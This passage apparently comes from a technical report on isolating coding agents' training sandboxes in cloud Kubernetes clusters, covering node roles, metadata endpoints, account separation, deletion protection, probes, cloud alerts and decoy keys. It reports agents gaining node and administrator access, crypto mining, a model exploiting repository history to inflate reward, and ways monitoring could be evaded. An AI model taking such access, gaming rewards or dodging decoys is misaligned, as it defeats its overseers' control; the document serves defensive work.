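According to AWS's *Amazon EKS node IAM role*, an EKS node needs AWS permissions only to look up information about machines in its network and download container images. Other permissions are optional or can move to a different role.

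The network plugin's permissions are a common example. By default the plugin uses the node's role, so any pod that can obtain the role's credentials can attach and detach network interfaces and change their addresses. An agent with those permissions could probably cut other pods off from the network. AWS recommends giving the plugin its own role and removing these permissions from the node's role.

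The driver that connects disks to pods needs similar care, because AWS's original policy for it covers every disk and snapshot in the account, including those the driver did not create. AWS now offers a version limited to resources with particular tags. If an operator attaches the original policy to the node's role, every pod that can reach the metadata endpoint can use its permissions.

Even a minimal node role isn't harmless, because it can still download private images. By default, EKS places the node's AWS role in the cluster's group for nodes, so the role is also the node's identity in Kubernetes. At Hugging Face, agents used a node's identity to request tokens for other pods' service accounts. Removing AWS permissions from the role does not prevent this.

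The access those tokens give depends on the other accounts' permissions. AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS* advises operators to remove unneeded permissions from the accounts of disk drivers and other software that runs on every node. It also recommends Kubernetes' built-in pod security standards, which restrict the creation of privileged containers outside system namespaces. Those standards would reject Sandman's guard, so a team that wants both protections could enforce its network rules in the cluster's network plugin instead.

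### Giving each workload its own role

Workload identity gives a pod its own cloud role, so the pod doesn't have to use the node's. Before AWS introduced its first method for EKS in 2019, teams either stored permanent keys in the cluster or relied on the node's role, according to Datadog Security Labs (2023). The node's role then had to include the permissions needed by everything that ran on the node.

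Most training sandboxes need no cloud role. Workload identity still protects them, because the operator can give the trainer, network plugin and monitoring tools separate roles and then remove those permissions from the node.

The older of AWS's two methods is IAM roles for service accounts (IRSA). A pod receives a signed token, and the AWS library in the pod exchanges it for temporary credentials. The role's trust policy specifies which service accounts may do this. If the policy names only a namespace, any service account in it qualifies, which could include the sandboxes' account if they share a namespace with the trainer. AWS recommends naming the cluster, the namespace and the service account.

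EKS Pod Identity, released in 2023, uses an agent on each node. The operator links a service account to a role, and the agent supplies the role's credentials to pods running under that account. AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* explains that the cluster adds the necessary token and settings when such a pod starts.

The credentials also carry tags with the names of the cluster, namespace and service account. A team can use these tags in an access rule that lets only the trainer write to its checkpoint bucket. The rule has to check all three tags, because another cluster can have a namespace and service account with the same names.

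AWS recommends Pod Identity over IRSA wherever possible. It needs less setup, and a program doesn't have to call AWS's token service each time it starts a session. With IRSA, those calls can hit rate limits, which matters if a task gives thousands of sandboxes a role. But IRSA lets a pod take a role in another AWS account directly, while Pod Identity needs an extra step.

Some tasks need cloud access, such as testing a library that uploads files. For these, the sandbox could have a role limited to one test bucket. An operator can also set a permissions boundary, which limits what the role can do even if someone later gives it a broader policy.

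### When the node's role is still available

Even with workload identity on EKS, a program in a pod can get the node's credentials unless the operator requires version 2 of the metadata service and sets the hop limit to 1, as AWS advises. AWS libraries try the pod's own role first, but that doesn't block access to the node's role.

According to the same guide, nodes created with eksctl, a common setup tool, or with AWS's official templates have a hop limit of 2 and accept both versions of the metadata service. If an operator gives every application its own role but keeps these settings, applications can still get the node's credentials from the metadata endpoint.

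Blocking the endpoint would break any software that still depends on the node's role, so an operator has to find that software and give it roles of its own before closing the endpoint to pods. AWS warns against turning the metadata service off completely, because some cluster software needs it. AWS also recommends forbidding untrusted pods from using the node's network, because the hop limit doesn't stop pods on that network from reaching the endpoint.

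Google combines the two steps in GKE, its managed Kubernetes service. Google Cloud's *About Workload Identity Federation for GKE* recommends workload identity in most cases. Workload identity runs through the GKE metadata server, which handles pods' metadata requests. Once the server is on, a pod on its own network can't use the node's default service account, according to Tenable's *5.4.1 Ensure the GKE Metadata Server is Enabled*. Pods that use the node's network are an exception.

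Older GKE nodes can still be exposed. Google Cloud says that new node pools (groups of similar nodes) use workload identity by default if the cluster has it enabled, but Tenable notes that enabling it doesn't change existing pools. Trend Micro says that pods have full access to the node's metadata if nobody has specified a setting. A team that adds workload identity to a long-running cluster therefore has to update or replace the old pools too.

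Azure's equivalent for AKS, its managed Kubernetes service, is Microsoft Entra Workload ID. An operator links a Kubernetes service account to an Azure identity, and software in the pod exchanges its Kubernetes token for an Azure access token. As on EKS, Workload ID doesn't remove the identity attached to the node's virtual machine, so the operator still has to block pods from the metadata endpoint.

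### Separate namespaces, clusters and accounts

Putting sandboxes in their own namespace limits the damage a sandbox could do with an account whose permissions apply only within that namespace. With such an account, it could delete other sandboxes but not a trainer in another namespace. The sandboxes would still share nodes with other work, and an account with cluster-wide permissions could still delete pods anywhere.

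This separation would break Sandman's cleanup, which relies on Kubernetes to delete leftover sandboxes along with the trainer's pod. Kubernetes does this only if the trainer's pod owns the sandboxes, and a pod can't own pods in another namespace. The team would need another way to clean up, or abandoned sandboxes could accumulate.

A separate cluster protects more because its API server accepts different accounts, so administrator rights in the sandbox cluster give none in the training cluster. But if both clusters are in the same AWS account, a role obtained in one may still allow someone to delete storage that the other uses. On Google Cloud, clusters in the same project also share one set of workload identities, so a sandbox can get the trainer's permissions if its namespace and service account have the same names as the trainer's.

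Running sandboxes in a separate cloud account also limits their roles, which can't read or delete a bucket in the training account unless that account grants them access. If the sandbox account holds only task images and test data, an agent with full control of it could not delete the checkpoints.

### Refusing deletion whatever the role allows

An account's administrators can forbid an action even for roles that have permission to perform it. AWS calls such a rule a service control policy and applies it through an organization, a group of accounts under common management. A request succeeds only if the role allows it and no such policy denies it.

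BeyondTrust recommends a deny rule that blocks every role from running root commands in AgentCore, except roles on an approved list. A training team could use the same kind of rule to forbid turning off versioning and deleting snapshots, encryption keys and old versions of files. Google Cloud's deny policies work similarly. Azure's resource locks can prevent someone from deleting a storage account, but they don't protect the files inside it.

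Rules that block deletion can interfere with normal work, since trainers often delete old checkpoints to save space. The role that does this needs an exemption, unless the storage service's own expiry rules delete the checkpoints instead. A sandbox that inherits an exempt role can still delete checkpoints. AWS's organization-level policies also don't restrict the organization's management account, so sandboxes should run in other accounts.

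They don't stop deletions inside Kubernetes either. AWS checks requests to its own services, while the cluster's API server controls who can delete a pod. Kubernetes roles can only grant permissions, so blocking particular deletions regardless of role requires an admission rule, which checks requests before the API server carries them out.

Administrators should also restrict AWS's `iam:PassRole` permission, which lets an identity attach a role to something it creates. An identity that can start a machine and attach an administrator role to it can use that role by running code on the machine. BeyondTrust says granting this permission too broadly creates most accidental routes to greater access in practice. A trainer that creates sandboxes should be able to attach only the sandbox's own role, or no role.

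### Protecting checkpoints and datasets

Deletion protection is a setting on an individual resource, such as a virtual machine or database, that blocks requests to delete it. It would stop a clean-up script that tries to delete every machine it finds. An agent whose role can also turn the setting off could do so and then delete the resource, unless an account-wide rule forbids changing the setting.

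Deletion protection doesn't stop an agent from overwriting a checkpoint, so files need versioning too. The trainer's role should be able to write new versions but not delete old ones. A retention lock prevents anyone from deleting a version before a chosen date, but the team then can't free the storage early, even if it saved the wrong files.

The old versions should last at least as long as the run. The hypothetical ten-day run saves 60 checkpoints. If each takes 500 GB, keeping them all takes 30 TB, which costs about $690 a month at 2.3 cents per gigabyte. The run itself costs about $308,000 at the on-demand GPU prices in Yan and colleagues' cost estimate, so versioning protects nearly all of that spending for roughly 0.2% more.

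Versioning doesn't keep data secret. An agent that can read a dataset or an unreleased model can copy it, and old versions give it more to copy.

### What each setting closes

| Setting | Path it closes | What it leaves open | Cost to the training team |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service-account token in the pod | Calls to the cluster's API server under the pod's account | The node's role, anonymous access, and any cloud role attached to the account | Almost none, unless a task needs Kubernetes |
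| Node role reduced to the minimum | Changing networks, disks or storage through the node's role | Downloading images, and the node's identity in Kubernetes | Finding what uses the role and moving those permissions |
| Workload identity | Other software's permissions in the node's role, once the operator removes them | The node's role on EKS and AKS until the endpoint is blocked; old node pools on GKE | A role for each workload, and updates to old software |
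| Separate namespace | Deleting the trainer with an account limited to the sandboxes' namespace | Shared nodes, cluster-wide accounts and cloud roles | A new way to clean up abandoned sandboxes |
| Separate cluster | Using Kubernetes accounts from one cluster in the other | Cloud roles in a shared account | A second cluster to maintain |
| Separate cloud account | Reaching the training account's resources with the sandboxes' roles | Other sandboxes, and anything the training account shares | Separate capacity, images and permissions |
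| Account-wide denial | The forbidden actions, for every role the rule covers | Reading, copying, exempt roles and deletions inside Kubernetes | Exceptions for legitimate clean-up |
| Deletion protection | Accidental deletion of a protected resource | Identities that can turn the protection off | An extra step when removing old resources |
| Versioning with a retention lock | Permanent loss of overwritten or deleted files | Reading and copying | Storage for old versions |

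Removing the token and turning on versioning take the least work, and a team can do both without moving its sandboxes. Separating accounts is a larger decision.

### Sharing the training cluster or using a separate account

The clearest advantage of sharing the training cluster, as Sandman does, is capacity. Demand for sandboxes comes in bursts, and a shared cluster can use the same machines for other jobs between bursts. With a separate account, either machines sit idle until the next burst or rollouts wait while new machines start.

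The machines also build up a cache of task images. In one set of Sandman's measurements, creating a sandbox took a median of 17.4 seconds when the node had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when the image was already there. A new cluster would start with no images, and one that adds nodes for each burst would often have to download them again.

Sandboxes are still a small part of the total cost. Yan and colleagues estimated that sandboxes in three of their campaigns cost 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs, at list prices. For the hypothetical run, that would be about $5,200–12,300. A separate account could add less than that, because the shared cluster's machines also cost money, or more if many machines sit idle.

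Latency is a weaker argument for sharing. Commands in Sandman returned in a median of 2 milliseconds, excluding any real work, while the slowest system in the same tests took about 200 milliseconds. Over a rollout of 100 commands, that difference adds about 20 seconds, or 2% of LEGO-RL's average attempt of 920 seconds. A connection between accounts in the same region would normally add far less.

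The main reason to separate is to limit how much other work a mistake can affect. About ten users outside Sandman's four campaigns ran at least 299 jobs with it, including one on 896 GPUs. If that job saved a checkpoint every four hours, deleting its pods could waste up to 3,584 GPU-hours, worth about $72,000 at the same prices. The shared cluster makes such a loss possible, but Sandman's tokenless pods and guards make it much less likely.

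Running sandboxes in a separate cluster with its own network also protects against overload. It would have contained two past incidents, neither of which involved a credential. In one, an evaluation created sandboxes so quickly that it overwhelmed the cluster's checks on new pods and disrupted other jobs. Yan and colleagues put the loss at no more than about 1,145 GPU-hours. In the other, a large test of Sandman used up network addresses that GPU nodes also needed.

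A separate account also makes recovery simpler. After agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company had to rebuild its cluster, database and storage. If a compromised account holds only sandboxes, a team can delete it and start again without having to suspect the machines that hold its models. The team would still have to check anything that passed from the sandboxes to the trainer.

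The hypothetical company would have trouble justifying a separate account on cost alone. Losing the trainer once wastes at most 256 GPU-hours, or about $5,100, which is no more than the estimated cost of the sandboxes, and versioning protects the checkpoints cheaply. The stronger reason for a separate account is to prevent harm that neither rerunning the lost work nor versioning can repair, such as stolen data, damage to other teams' jobs and doubt about whether the infrastructure is still safe.

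A company that trains one small model in an account with little else in it can reasonably share the cluster. A separate account makes more sense for a laboratory with unreleased models, or for tasks that give sandboxes a cloud role or an open network connection.

A dedicated group of nodes inside the shared cluster is a cheaper compromise. Those nodes can have a minimal role and a hop limit of 1, while other teams keep the settings their software needs. The drawback is less flexible capacity. When Amazon's team accidentally restricted some jobs to one type of machine, nine jobs stalled because the 115 nodes of that type were full, although the cluster had room elsewhere.

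A team that chooses a separate account still has to connect the trainer to it. The trainer needs a role that can create and delete sandboxes there and do nothing else. The sandbox account should have no role that works in the training account, and the trainer should open every connection. If a task needs a dataset, the team can copy it into the sandbox account so that the sandboxes don't need access to the original.

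## How can a team check that a path is closed?

A team can read its configuration to see whether a path is meant to be closed, or it can try the forbidden connection from inside a sandbox. Amazon's team tried the connection and found the six Sandman pods that could reach the internet despite their labels.

The team found the pods while grading official and empty patches to check its tasks. Yan and colleagues traced the wrong labels to the provider. Only the patched version from campaigns C and D installed the outbound guard along with the label.

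The other 2,540 pods with that label in the namespace did have the guard, so a spot check could easily have missed the fault. A random sample of 100 of the 2,546 pods would have had only about a 21% chance of including at least one of the six. The label was a reliable sign of the guard on pods from one version of the provider, but not on pods from another.

The six pods ran stored patches rather than an agent, so the fault exposed nothing to a model. But a task whose tests need the internet would have passed the check and then failed in training, where a working guard would block its access.

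The provider now applies the label only if it also installs the rules. The team confirmed the fix by trying connections and name lookups. The fix covers only pods the provider creates, because anyone else who can create pods in the namespace can still add the label by hand.

### Probing every sandbox at start-up

Each sandbox in Snowflake's Arctic-SWE system starts by trying to connect to three addresses: AWS's metadata endpoint over IPv4, the same endpoint over IPv6, and the address where ECS serves container credentials. If any connection succeeds, the rollout fails. Liu and colleagues use this test to check that the cluster is enforcing its network policy, because Kubernetes can accept and store a policy without enforcing it.

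The probe is stricter than necessary because it tests whether a sandbox can open a connection, which is easier than getting a credential. On a node with a hop limit of 1, a sandbox may be able to connect without receiving a metadata token, and its rollout would still fail. The probe therefore fails some safe rollouts, but it also detects nodes where version 1 of the metadata service is still on.

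A trainer should treat a failed probe as an infrastructure fault and retry in a new sandbox. If it gave the rollout a reward of zero, it would penalize the model for a network mistake.

Sandman's probe compares declared settings with actual ones, mainly to keep grading fair. It runs inside each grading pod before the tests and covers outbound access, memory, processor limits, the user account, the time limit, the time zone and a setting that controls randomness in Python.

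Of the probe's 7,514 stored readings, 116 from 85 pods showed a memory limit that differed from the declared one, with one value at 16 GiB and the other at 8 GiB. A network setting could differ from its declaration in the same way.

### What each probe would miss

The table shows how the two probes would handle different faults, judging by what each one tests.

| Fault | Arctic-SWE's start-up probe | Sandman's configuration probe |
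|---|---|---|
| The sandbox has no outbound rules | Catches it if a metadata address answers | Catches it in grading pods declared as closed |
| The rules block the internet but not the metadata endpoint | Catches it | Could miss it, if it tries only a public address |
| The rules block the metadata endpoint but not the internet | Misses it | Catches it |
| The template declares an open network by mistake | Catches it if a metadata address answers | Misses it, because the actual setting matches the declared one |
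| The sandbox can reach EKS Pod Identity's credential addresses | Misses it | Could miss it |
| A token or key is in a file or environment variable | Misses it | Misses it |

Sandman's probe also leaves rollout sandboxes unchecked, because it runs only before grading. Those sandboxes depend on the guard's own start-up containers.

A training team could combine the two approaches. Its probe would try every metadata and container-credential address, one public address, a name lookup, the cluster's API server, and the ports of Ray and of another sandbox's command daemon. It would also search the environment and the usual credential files for anything that looks like a key, and try to write to each shared directory. Most of these tests take a fraction of a second if the request is refused. If the request is blocked without a reply, the test runs until it times out, so the probe should run the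 tests in parallel with a short time limit.

### Checking the probe itself

A failed connection can mean that the path is closed or that the probe is broken. If the image lacks the program the probe uses, every connection fails and every sandbox looks safe. To rule this out, the team can run the probe in a sandbox deliberately left open, on a cluster with nothing to damage, and confirm that the probe reports the opening.

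Amazon's team tested its configuration probe in a similar way. It declared a wrong time limit and a wrong randomness setting for 240 new pods, and the probe rejected all 240. Yan and colleagues note that this doesn't show the probe would catch a wrong value in every other field, one of which is outbound access.

A probe also shouldn't rely on a program's own report of success. In an earlier version of Sandman's command daemon, a failed command could look successful if its status message arrived in two pieces. When the team reproduced the fault, the daemon reported success for all 200 failing commands. A set-up script run through such a daemon could fail to install a protection and still appear to have worked.

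Liu and colleagues reached the same conclusion while working on a different protection. Their system deletes the part of each repository's history that holds the official fix. It tolerates errors in each deletion step so that a slow clean-up can't end a rollout, but this means a complete failure also goes unreported. The team therefore checks afterwards that no branches, tags or links to outside copies remain. The check showed that an earlier training run had gone 240 steps without the protection.

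The probe has to cover every way a sandbox can be created. Sandman's mislabelled pods came from an unpatched provider, and its grading pods without access tokens came from a fallback that bypassed the shared pool. A team that tests only the normal route would miss both. The simplest solution is to run the probe in each new sandbox, as Arctic-SWE does.

A start-up probe can't detect later changes, such as a colleague's new network policy that opens a route halfway through a run. Repeating the probe inside the sandbox is less reliable, because by then the agent may have altered the programs the probe uses. A safer method is to start a clean sandbox from the same template at regular intervals and probe that.

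### Why watching agents is no substitute

A team might instead run 1,000 test rollouts, review what the agents did, and start training if none of them misused any access. But a clean result leaves room for a substantial rate of misuse. If each rollout independently has a probability p of misuse, the chance that all 1,000 are clean is

(1 − p)^1000.

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the team can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, the 3.1 million sandboxes that Sandman created in two weeks would include about 9,300 cases. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need about 3 million clean test rollouts.

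The calculation also assumes that the rollouts are independent. Suppose the 1,000 rollouts are eight attempts at each of 125 tasks, and attempts at the same task always behave alike. The test then has only 125 independent observations, and the upper limit rises to about 2.4%.

Training also changes the model, so the rate measured in an early test may not last. Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model without deleting the repository history. The model looked through that history in about 5% of rollouts at step 10 and in 99% by step 200. This raised the average reward by 0.30, where a solved task earns 1. The team's main runs used 128 rollouts per step, so a test of 1,000 rollouts is equivalent to fewer than eight steps of training.

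A separate evaluation would have given little warning. When the same team ran one with the history and the network left open, a model of this size used the shortcuts much less than a 27-billion-parameter model did.

A probe gives stronger evidence about whether a particular path is closed than watching agents does, because its result doesn't depend on what the model tends to do. If the network plugin blocks connections to the metadata endpoint, it blocks them at step 200 as well as at step 10. Watching agents is still useful for finding paths that nobody thought to probe. At Alibaba, a firewall alert led the team to discover an outside connection and cryptocurrency mining during training.

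### Alerts from cloud providers

Google Cloud's security monitoring can report a finding, rated low severity by default, when an AI agent requests a service-account token from the metadata server. Google advises the operator to look for other findings on the same agent from around the same time, which may show whether the request was malicious or just poor practice.

A low rating is reasonable for deployed agents, since the platform gives them an identity and ordinary libraries request tokens for it. An agent fixing a Python bug in a training sandbox has no reason to request a token, so a training team should treat the same event as urgent.

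Few training teams could currently use this finding. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview*, it is still in preview, relies on the agent's logs, and covers only agents on Google's hosting service. It does not cover sandboxes on an ordinary Kubernetes cluster.

The same product can detect port scans, cryptocurrency mining and searches for private keys, but it wasn't designed for coding tasks at training scale. One of its detectors reports any use of a compiler, which coding agents run all the time. The monitoring process can take up to a minute to start, so a short-lived grading sandbox could be gone before then.

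AWS's equivalent is part of GuardDuty, its threat-detection service. GuardDuty raises an alert when someone uses an instance's temporary credentials from outside AWS. Since January 2022, it has also raised one when the request comes from an address that belongs to a different AWS account (AWS, 2022). Before then, thieves could avoid the alert by using the credentials from their own AWS account.

These alerts are useful if an agent sends the node's credentials to another machine. But an agent that uses the node's role from its own sandbox wouldn't normally trigger them, because the request comes from the machine the credentials belong to. Operators can also suppress alerts for outside addresses they trust, as AWS explains. If a team does this for a company-wide proxy, it would also hide misuse that passes through the proxy.

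AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* describes another group of alerts that could detect misuse from inside the sandbox. A machine-learning model compares each request with the identity's usual activity, including where the request came from and which operation it used. By default, GuardDuty rates unusual requests to delete or change resources as high severity and unusual requests to list them as low.

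The alert for unusual deletions uses AWS's log of management actions. That log covers deleting a firewall group, but by default it doesn't cover overwriting a checkpoint file or deleting a pod through Kubernetes. To detect those two actions, a team has to turn on logging for the storage bucket and the cluster's API server.

An alert about a node's role doesn't identify which of the node's sandboxes was responsible. To find the right rollout, the team needs its own record of which sandbox ran on which node and when.

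### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a real key with no permissions that a team places where an agent might look, such as an environment variable or a settings file. No legitimate program needs it, so any attempt to use it is worth investigating. The cloud provider logs the rejected request, and that log entry can trigger an alarm.

The Stony Brook experiment with decoy Docker images attracted bots built to steal keys, so it doesn't show how often an agent in training would try a key it found.

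An agent behind an outbound guard can't reach the cloud provider, so its attempt to use a decoy key leaves no trace in the provider's log. The trainer can instead search the recorded commands and output for the key's text. If every sandbox has a different decoy key, a match also identifies the rollout, even if the key turns up weeks later on another machine.

Ordinary software will set off some alarms. AWS's libraries normally look for a key in the environment before they contact the metadata endpoint, so a test that calls AWS would use the decoy key even if the agent never decided to. These alarms are still useful, because without the decoy the same test would have used the node's role.

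The team also has to decide how to handle the rollout's reward. Excluding the rollout from the model's update avoids reinforcing the search for keys. A penalty is riskier because, over thousands of rollouts, the model might learn to recognize decoys while still using real keys.

Each of these alarms goes off only after something has happened:

| Alarm | What has already happened | What it doesn't notice |
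|---|---|---|
| Google's finding for a metadata token | The agent has requested a token and may have it | Sandboxes outside Google's agent hosting service |
| AWS's alert for credentials used elsewhere | Someone has copied the credentials and tried to use them | Use from the original machine |
| AWS's alert for unusual deletions | The control plane has received the request and may have carried it out | Overwritten files and deleted pods |
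| Decoy credential | The agent or its software has tried a key that can do nothing | Use of any real credential |

A decoy gives the earliest warning of the four if the agent tries it before a real key. An agent that finds a working role first may never try the decoy.
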